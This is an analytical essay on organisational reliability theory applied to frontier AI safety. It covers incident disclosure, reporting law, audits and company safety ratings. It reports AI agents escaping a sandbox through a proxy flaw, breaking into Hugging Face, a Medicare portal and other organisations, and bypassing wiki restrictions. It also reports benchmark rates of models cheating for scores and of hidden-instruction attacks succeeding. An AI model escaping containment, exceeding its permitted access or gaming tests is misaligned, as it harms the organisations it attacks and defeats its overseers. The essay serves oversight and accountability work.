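Social scientists disagree about whether any organisation can learn well enough to prevent accidents in its most dangerous systems. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Operators need the freedom to improvise when a system is complex, but tight coupling requires strict central control, and Perrow thought no organisation could provide both. His main evidence came from case studies, above all Three Mile Island. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

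A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that seemed to contradict him. In the 1980s they spent long periods on American aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. In these "high-reliability organisations", as the group called them, leaders put safety first, several people checked the same thing, and crews trained constantly. On a carrier, officers normally gave the orders, but when the deck got busy, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. This was direct evidence that people can combine central control with local judgement, at least for a time.

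Both theories have weaknesses. The Berkeley researchers studied organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed, so they could not show which habits produced the reliability. An aircraft carrier can also suspend flights in peacetime, which makes it less tightly coupled than a reactor. Perrow offered no measure of complexity or coupling. He also predicted no accident rate, so his claim that accidents are inevitable is hard to disprove, because any period without one can be dismissed as too short.

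The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose them as a hard case for Perrow's theory because the military had strong discipline and enormous resources, and had never accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon. He found many more close calls in the archives than that record suggested. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots in nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off, believing war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

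Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow better. He also found that units had hidden or played down their mistakes to protect themselves, which weakened the learning that the Berkeley group's theory relied on. La Porte objected that his group had never claimed good organisation could prevent every accident, and that the theories answered different questions. The close calls don't settle the dispute, because the officer on the runway can be taken as proof either that the system works or that it nearly failed. Sagan's finding that units concealed mistakes is more useful, because an organisation can change that.

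The theories differ most sharply over whether more safeguards help. The Berkeley researchers would expect an additional check to reduce the risk if people maintain it and train with it. Perrow would expect some checks to create new ways for a disaster to happen. In 1966, some of the fuel in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit melted after a piece of metal came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. The reactor's builders had added the metal late in construction as a safety measure. Sagan describes a more alarming case, a bomber that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 with four hydrogen bombs aboard. It had been watching over a radar station so that, if contact was lost, commanders could tell whether the cause was an attack or a broken telephone line. If the bomber had hit the station and a bomb had exploded, the accident would have looked like an attack.

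OpenAI's sandbox had a weakness of this type. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through an unknown flaw in a package-cache proxy. The proxy was part of the isolation, since such a proxy lets isolated programs install software without connecting to the internet themselves. This is a good reason to keep each layer simple and to examine how it connects to the others, but not to do without layers.

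### What AI developers disclosed in 2026

AI developers produced many near misses in 2026, though some of these events also did real, limited harm. Four cases show how differently the news came out:

| Event | When it happened | Disclosure | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic announced it on 30 July | Pause of higher-risk training environments |
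| An OpenAI agent breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September | Prompt notification, a longer search of old records and more monitoring |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI published its full report in August | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Anthropic's models file 20 incomplete US visa applications | May and August | Anthropic told the government and disclosed it in October | Anthropic told the White House that the activity had stopped |

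The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then tried the Medicare portal and succeeded. The failed attempt was a near miss, and an alert from a monitor at that point might have prevented the break-in.

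OpenAI found the breach while searching old records after the Hugging Face attack, and had documented it internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It used an address for tips from the public, and staff read the email the next afternoon. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until 19 September. The government therefore caused some of the delay, though far less than OpenAI did.

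OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but accepted that it should have given partial information sooner. Under the ASRS rules, a pilot who waited 29 days after discovering a violation to report it would lose protection from penalties. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

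Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on developers to search their own records thoroughly. A developer that has disclosed no incidents may have had none, or may not have looked for them. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs.

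Services Australia rated the breach as low in impact because OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. A precursor analyst would also ask which protections separated the agent from those records, and how likely they were to hold against a more capable model. Nobody has a model of AI accidents good enough to estimate that likelihood to within a factor of ten. But an investigator could list which protections failed, which worked and which were never tested, and that list would be more informative than a rating based on the outcome.

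Other disclosures came later or under pressure. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents bypassed the restrictions on a German wiki and posted about 18,000 messages there, but the case became public only in September. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* reports that the European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI.

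### What developers have to report

Several laws require incident reports, but their definitions leave out most of these events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "critical safety incidents". The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises these as events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027, with essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta judge that no escape so far has clearly met the definition, and Californian officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not.

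The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines these incidents mainly by their outcomes, such as death, serious damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission's non-binding guidance adds cybersecurity breaches. Lawyers also dispute whether the Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack anyway, and the EU's AI Office found the information insufficient and opened an investigation. The office had sent its first formal requests for information under the Act on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Developers can face fines for giving false or misleading answers to such requests.

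No American federal law clearly requires these reports. In October the White House's new AI task force called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but it named no penalty and no way to monitor compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force then put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process, while three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. The task force is considering a mandatory rule and has until about the start of February 2027 to advise the president. The milestones it agreed with the companies on 3 December covered auditors, board committees and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord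 on Thursday* (2026). Australia is also considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends extending incident reporting laws to near misses and to events during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of serious cases and making developers share the lessons with the rest of the industry. These changes would bring AI reporting closer to the nuclear industry's system, where the duty to report does not depend on whether anyone was hurt.

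GovAI also wants governments to try out legal protection for developers that report early and candidly. But Jay Clayton, the head of the American task force, said of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," as quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A company that expects a lawsuit for every incident it records has a reason to look less carefully for incidents, but a general amnesty would remove the penalty for carelessness. Aviation protects only people who report promptly and did not break the rules on purpose, and it excludes accidents.

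AI has no working equivalent of the ASRS. The closest plan is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), proposed in August by a group of more than 120 technology organisations around Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that the draft provides for confidential reports of incidents and near misses, joint analysis and independent governance. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted there, expects near misses to be the most valuable part, since nobody publishes cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails. But SAFE would leave existing legal obligations in place, so it could offer companies confidentiality but not protection from penalties. The ASRS offers pilots both because the regulator that could punish them agreed to hold back.

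## How an outsider can tell what level of care a team has reached

Suppose an insurer is comparing two chemical plants that have each run for five years without an explosion. Shutdown systems are needed so rarely that a plant with a serious hidden fault would probably have the same clean record as a plant without one. The insurer therefore has to judge from indirect signs how carefully each team works.

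Anyone judging a frontier AI developer has the same difficulty. ChatGPT appeared only about four years ago, and developers replace their best models every few months, so no model builds up a long record.

### What a sign is worth

A sign is useful if a careful team is much more likely to show it than a careless one. This is the same ratio that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for judging evidence in a safety case, and it tells the judge how far to change an earlier opinion:

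odds after = odds before × P(sign if careful) ÷ P(sign if careless)

As an illustration, suppose that one team in ten works to the standard of critical engineering, so the odds that a given team does are 1 to 9. The judge then learns that the team has published a safety policy. If 90% of careful teams and 80% of careless ones publish such a policy, the odds become:

1/9 × 0.9/0.8 = 0.125

That is a probability of about 11%, compared with 10% before. Now suppose the judge learns instead that the team cancelled a finished product, at great cost, because of a safety problem. If 50% of careful teams have done this and 5% of careless ones, the odds become:

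1/9 × 0.5/0.05 ≈ 1.11

The probability rises to about 53%. For a team that has never cancelled anything, it falls only to about 5.5%, because half of the careful teams have not needed to cancel anything either.

A sign of care can become weaker evidence over time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a frontier AI safety policy, and dates the first one to September 2023. Publishing one was unusual then. Now that many developers have one and California requires large developers to publish one, a careless company will probably have one too.

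The reason for a decision matters as much as its cost. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Sam Altman said that users would not have liked the model. If 25% of careless companies would also cancel a model for that reason, the ratio falls from 10 to 2 and the probability reaches only 18%.

Several weak signs can add up, but only if they are independent. Ten signs as weak as the published policy would raise the probability from 10% to about 27% if each came about separately. If one communications department produced all ten, together they would be little stronger evidence than one. Redundant channels that share a cause of failure have the same problem.

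A bad sign can also cancel a good one. Suppose outsiders discover that the team hid an incident, which 5% of careful teams and 30% of careless ones would do. The probability that the team is careful would then fall from 53% to about 16%.

Nobody has measured these percentages for AI developers, and sensible judges could choose very different ones. The calculation is still useful because it makes the judge ask whether a careless team would have done the same thing. Most corporate safety pages are weak evidence of care because a careless team would have published them too.

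### Six dimensions of an adequate project

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote one of the earliest lists of signs for AI projects in 2017. MIRI's staff repeatedly tried to revise it and finally published a nearly unedited version in 2022. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, asks whether a project that might build AGI has:

- trustworthy command, meaning that the people with real control understand the danger and will act on it
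- research closure, the ability to keep dangerous findings from spreading
- strong operational security, so that nobody can steal the work
- a commitment to the common good
- an alignment mindset, meaning that the team expects alignment to be hard and lets this shape the design
- enough resources to stay ahead of rivals while it works on safety.

He describes several grades for each dimension. The lowest is "token", and "adequate" is the grade he thinks a project needs. The distance between the two is large:

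| Dimension | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | A major government could not steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort |
| Common good | Leaders talk vaguely about sharing the benefits | Leaders have an explicit long-term commitment to humanity's considered wishes, and put avoiding harm first |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely understand that an AI may not do what they want | A technical leader with a deep understanding of alignment has almost unlimited influence, and the team monitors whether its written assumptions are true |
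| Resources | Enough money and talent to attract more | A lead of about two years over everyone else |

In a strategy summary from the same year, which a colleague quotes in the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, MIRI judged that no existing project met all the conditions. MIRI also required developers to be able to explain what every part of their system was doing, and to allow only changes that preserved this understanding. No developer of a large language model could meet that requirement today.

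The alignment mindset is a form of what the security specialist Bruce Schneier calls the security mindset, the habit of seeing how a system could be made to fail. In a dialogue published in 2017, Yudkowsky contrasts it with "ordinary paranoia". A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines a thief copying the file of users' passwords, and encrypts it. But the computer has to keep the key somewhere, and the thief may find that too. A programmer with a security mindset has the computer store only a scrambled version of each password, from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The computer scrambles whatever a user types and compares the result with the stored version, so it doesn't need the passwords or a key.

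The encrypted file is safe from the thief the programmer imagined, as long as nobody finds the key. The scrambled file doesn't depend on that assumption, so it also protects against thieves the programmer didn't think of. An AI developer faces a similar choice when its agents escape through a flaw in a sandbox. It can repair the flaw and wait for the next one, or it can physically disconnect the training cluster so that its safety depends on fewer things.

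An outsider could gauge a team's level of care by asking which assumptions its system's safety depends on and what would happen if each were false. A team with ordinary paranoia would be more likely to list attacks it has blocked.

### Objections to the list

Some of the six dimensions are poor signs of care for an outsider. A company that keeps its research secret and guards it well is harder to examine, so an adequate project could look just like a secretive and careless one. Evaluators with confidential access could solve part of this problem. The resource requirement is an even weaker sign, because a reckless company will also try to gain a two-year lead, and a careful one may make the race worse by trying.

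The list also depends on disputed views about AI. Yudkowsky thinks an adequate project should build the least capable AGI that would prevent others from causing a disaster, and give it only limited tasks. In the discussion, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubted that limited tasks are easier to align. She argued that an instruction to do something simple "without undesirable side effects" is much more complex than it looks, while what an agent wants may have a compact mathematical description. Yudkowsky replied that learning what humans want would be much harder, because people who rate an AI's behaviour can be fooled. A judge who agreed with Kosoy would not mark a project down for having more ambitious aims.

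The AI researcher Quintin Pope questioned the comparison with computer security in 2023. He argued that security is an unusual field because intelligent attackers search for the one weak point, and that training a neural network usually involves no such opponent. His point is reasonable for accidents, but it applies less well to safeguards against misuse, which people do attack, or to agents that search for a way out of a sandbox.

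Nobody has tested whether projects that do well on these dimensions have fewer accidents, which is the most basic objection to the list. It comes from one person's reasoning about a technology that did not yet exist. Nuclear power has at least some data on whether visible signs of care correlate with better performance.

### Evidence from nuclear plants

In 2010, American researchers sent staff at almost every nuclear power plant in the country a survey about safety culture (an organisation's shared beliefs and habits about safety). Staff rated their agreement with statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a scale from 1 to 7. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) analysed 2,876 responses from 63 sites and compared each site's average score with its performance in 2010 and 2011.

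A correlation of −1 would mean that problems fell perfectly in line as scores rose, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The figures for the overall survey score were:

| Measure of plant performance | Same year | Following year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Safety complaints by staff to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
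| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.31 |
| Injuries to workers | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

Across all eleven measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations were statistically significant. If the survey were unrelated to performance, we would expect about one by chance, though the measures overlap, so the 22 tests aren't independent. The significant correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, which Morrow and colleagues call a medium effect. Earlier reviews of many industries found similar correlations with accidents and injuries, between −0.22 and −0.39.

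A medium effect is only modest evidence. If survey scores and shutdowns both followed bell curves, a correlation of −0.37 would mean that about 62% of the plants with fewer shutdowns than average had above-average scores, compared with 38% of the others. An above-average score would then be about 1.6 times as likely at a plant with fewer shutdowns, and evidence of that strength would raise a probability from 10% to 15%. An outsider should give a good survey result more weight than a published policy but far less than a costly decision to cancel a product.

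Some questions tracked performance much better than others. Nearly everyone agreed that raising safety concerns was their own responsibility, with an average of 6.54 out of 7, and these answers had little connection with most measures of performance. The more useful questions asked whether colleagues promptly identified and reported problems. Sites that scored low on this "questioning attitude" tended to have more complaints to the regulator, with correlations of −0.41 in the same year and −0.48 in the next. People readily claim good values for themselves, so an outsider will learn more by asking staff what their colleagues do.

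Morrow and colleagues describe a five-year study that supports the same conclusion. The safety behaviour of a group's members predicted the group's accidents the following year, but the group's attitude to safety did not.

The survey's failure to predict injuries is also informative, because a plant can be good at preventing falls and burns while its reactor or pressure vessels deteriorate. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had taken a low injury rate as a sign that the refinery was safe. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it treated fewer rude or inaccurate answers as evidence that its agents would not escape.

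The study cannot show that a good culture caused good performance, because many breakdowns at a plant may have made its staff gloomier about safety. Most of the relationships were weaker or less consistent a year later. The outcomes were fairly common events, since no plant had a meltdown. The researchers also warn that nobody has established a score above which a safety culture counts as healthy. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, an older survey at a single plant, found that a scale designed to measure safety culture did not distinguish between groups that researchers expected to differ.

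Fear can distort such measures too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) links severe safety problems at the Millstone and Davis-Besse plants to managers who ignored workers' concerns or retaliated against them. Frightened workers may complain less, so an outsider who sees no complaints has to find out whether staff are satisfied or afraid to complain.

Researchers could not repeat this study for frontier AI, because there are too few companies. With nine developers, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant, well above any that the nuclear study found for the overall survey score. An outsider can still use the survey questions, but someone independent has to ask them and protect the staff who answer.

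### Four levels of audit

How much a sign is worth also depends on whether anyone has checked it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit's conclusions. Auditors at the higher levels see more and take less on trust:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit could establish | Feasible now? |
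|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, during a limited period | Properties of a particular system | Yes, as the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Stronger conclusions about the company's systems and processes | No |
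| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor | That the company is not hiding anything important | No |

Brundage and colleagues would match auditors' access to the scope of each audit and the level of assurance wanted. That access could include a model's internals, its training process, records of how the company uses its computers, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff.

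The levels differ, for example, in how an auditor would check a company's claim that monitors watch every training run. At AAL-1, the auditor might test the monitor on runs that the company selected and report how many simulated attacks it caught. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the company's list of runs with the monitor's own records and ask engineers about any exceptions. These checks would probably have exposed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before its agents attacked Hugging Face. At AAL-3, the auditor might check the list itself against other records instead of trusting it. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out the possibility that the company had deliberately left a run off every list, perhaps by accounting for the use of all its AI chips.

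Brundage and colleagues published the proposal in January 2026, before Anthropic let METR employees work inside the company. That arrangement has features of AAL-2, since METR can examine the organisation as well as a single model. It falls well short of AAL-4, because METR depends on Anthropic for the information it sees.

Under the proposal, auditors would also have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between an auditing job and a job at a company they audited. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Every audit conclusion would state the conditions under which it held and lapse when they changed. An audit of a monitor, for example, might lapse when the company trained a model that could conceal its reasoning.

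Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for audits. This doesn't justify dismissing the levels, which also make it easier to see the limits of those organisations' present work.

A more serious limitation is that an auditor needs a standard to judge against, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. If a policy requires "sufficient" safeguards, even an auditor with perfect access can confirm only that the company considered them sufficient. Even a high level of assurance is also limited to what the company knows and does, so if nobody understands why a model behaves as it does, an honest company cannot explain it to the auditor.

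### Company ratings

Most outsiders will never see an audit in full, so they may turn to published ratings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected public documents and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, from A+ to F. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades.

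| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D− | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | F |
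| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It is the area closest to catastrophic failure, and no company scored above D+. The experts' recommendations resemble the practices of older industries. The experts want Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, and OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its internal safety advisers and to assess a model before its staff use it widely.

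They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as the voluntary system eroding before governments have built a lasting alternative. This is a reason for an outsider to give little credit for any promise that a company can withdraw when keeping it becomes expensive.

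The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot verify the companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It could not assess how well the companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this, and it warns that its method may undervalue safety culture.

A rating like this can miss a lot, because it is based on public information and so leaves out whatever the companies have not yet found or disclosed. The experts used evidence available by 3 June 2026 and gave OpenAI the highest score for risk assessment. Less than six weeks later, its agents attacked Hugging Face. The experts also placed Anthropic first without knowing that its models had already begun breaking into other organisations.

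SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management, examines the narrower question of what companies have promised in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 51%. These figures describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

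The gap between 18% and 51% suggests that companies could improve a lot by adopting the best existing commitments. The gap was widest for governance, where those commitments would have earned 75% but the median company earned 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on looking for kinds of risk nobody had yet identified. This is like running the chemical plant with no target for its shutdown system and an incomplete hazard analysis.

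Stelling and colleagues looked for commitments, not for evidence that companies kept them or that they would work. A company could therefore raise its score by writing better documents. But it also has a legal reason to write vaguer ones, since California can fine a developer for violating its own framework. A violation is easier to prove against a careful company that makes precise promises than against a careless one that promises to act "as appropriate".

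Both ratings put Anthropic first, but they are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence when it assessed safety frameworks, so the agreement between the ratings is weaker evidence than it would be if they were separate. Both also reward disclosure. That is sensible, because careful teams have more to show, but it may make a company that publishes more look safer than an equally careful one that says little.

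A different kind of rating tests the models themselves. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Attackers who hid instructions in material a model was reading succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against one of Nvidia's open models.

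Differences this large probably reflect real differences in training, and Gray Swan can measure them without any company admitting anything. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings, though it also develops benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. However, the scores cover failures common enough to count, as injury rates in a refinery do, and a developer could bring cheating down to 0.8% by ordinary trial and error.

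### Ten signs to ask for

An outsider with some access, such as an insurer, a large customer or a regulator, can learn more by asking for a team's records than by relying on a public rating. Records from before a decision are better evidence than explanations written afterwards, because the team could not have adjusted them to fit the outcome. It also helps if the outsider chooses what to examine, since a careless team can prepare one impressive example but would struggle to do the same for every case. For example, the outsider could pick one incident at random and follow it from the first alert to the finished repair.

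The table lists ten such requests. The most useful are for evidence that would take nearly as much work to fake as to produce honestly, such as the record of predictions or the count of joint failures.

| What to ask for | Ordinary practice | Critical practice | How a team could fake it | What is public about frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The highest yearly chance of catastrophe the team accepts | Words such as "sufficient" | A number set before the design, with its derivation | Choose assumptions that produce the right number | The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set no maximum |
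| The dated list of hazards | A list of known problems | A list that grew during the work and changed the design | Mark hazards as closed without solving them, as happened with the Nimrod | Broad categories of risk, with little on how companies search for new ones |
| The number of attacks that got past two protections together | A separate score for each protection | Joint failures counted and shared causes removed | Test only attacks that one protection is known to stop | OpenAI describes its layers but appears to have published no joint count |
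| Predictions made before tests or release, with the results | Average scores and pass marks | An explanation for every large error | Show only the successful predictions | OpenAI has published a comparison for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but the method cannot reach the rarest |
| The full safety case, with objections and replies | A summary written for the launch | Changes to the system that a critic forced | Record only objections that are easy to answer | Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report and METR's review; OpenAI's cases appear to be private |
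| The names of those who can stop the work, and their latest refusals | The manager responsible for the schedule decides | Someone outside the project has to agree | Give a committee the power but not the information | A board committee can block OpenAI's releases, but need not approve each one |
| Decisions that cost money or time, and what triggered them | Action after somebody has suffered harm | A stop before harm, under a rule written in advance | Present a commercial delay as caution | OpenAI cancelled a model and Anthropic delayed one, both on their own judgement |
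| All incidents and near misses, with dates of discovery and disclosure | Only events that hurt a customer | Many small reports, prompt warnings and finished repairs | Search less, or define "incident" narrowly | Several cases from 2026, some of which the affected organisation or the press revealed first |
| Confidential interviews with current and former staff | An internal satisfaction survey | Staff can describe a concern they raised and what changed | Choose or coach the people who speak | OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview; former staff say colleagues are afraid to speak |
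| The outside auditor's contract | A short test of a finished model | The auditor chooses what to examine and can publish | Give wide access to the least troubling parts | METR has broad access at Anthropic; OpenAI agrees the scope with each of its four evaluators |
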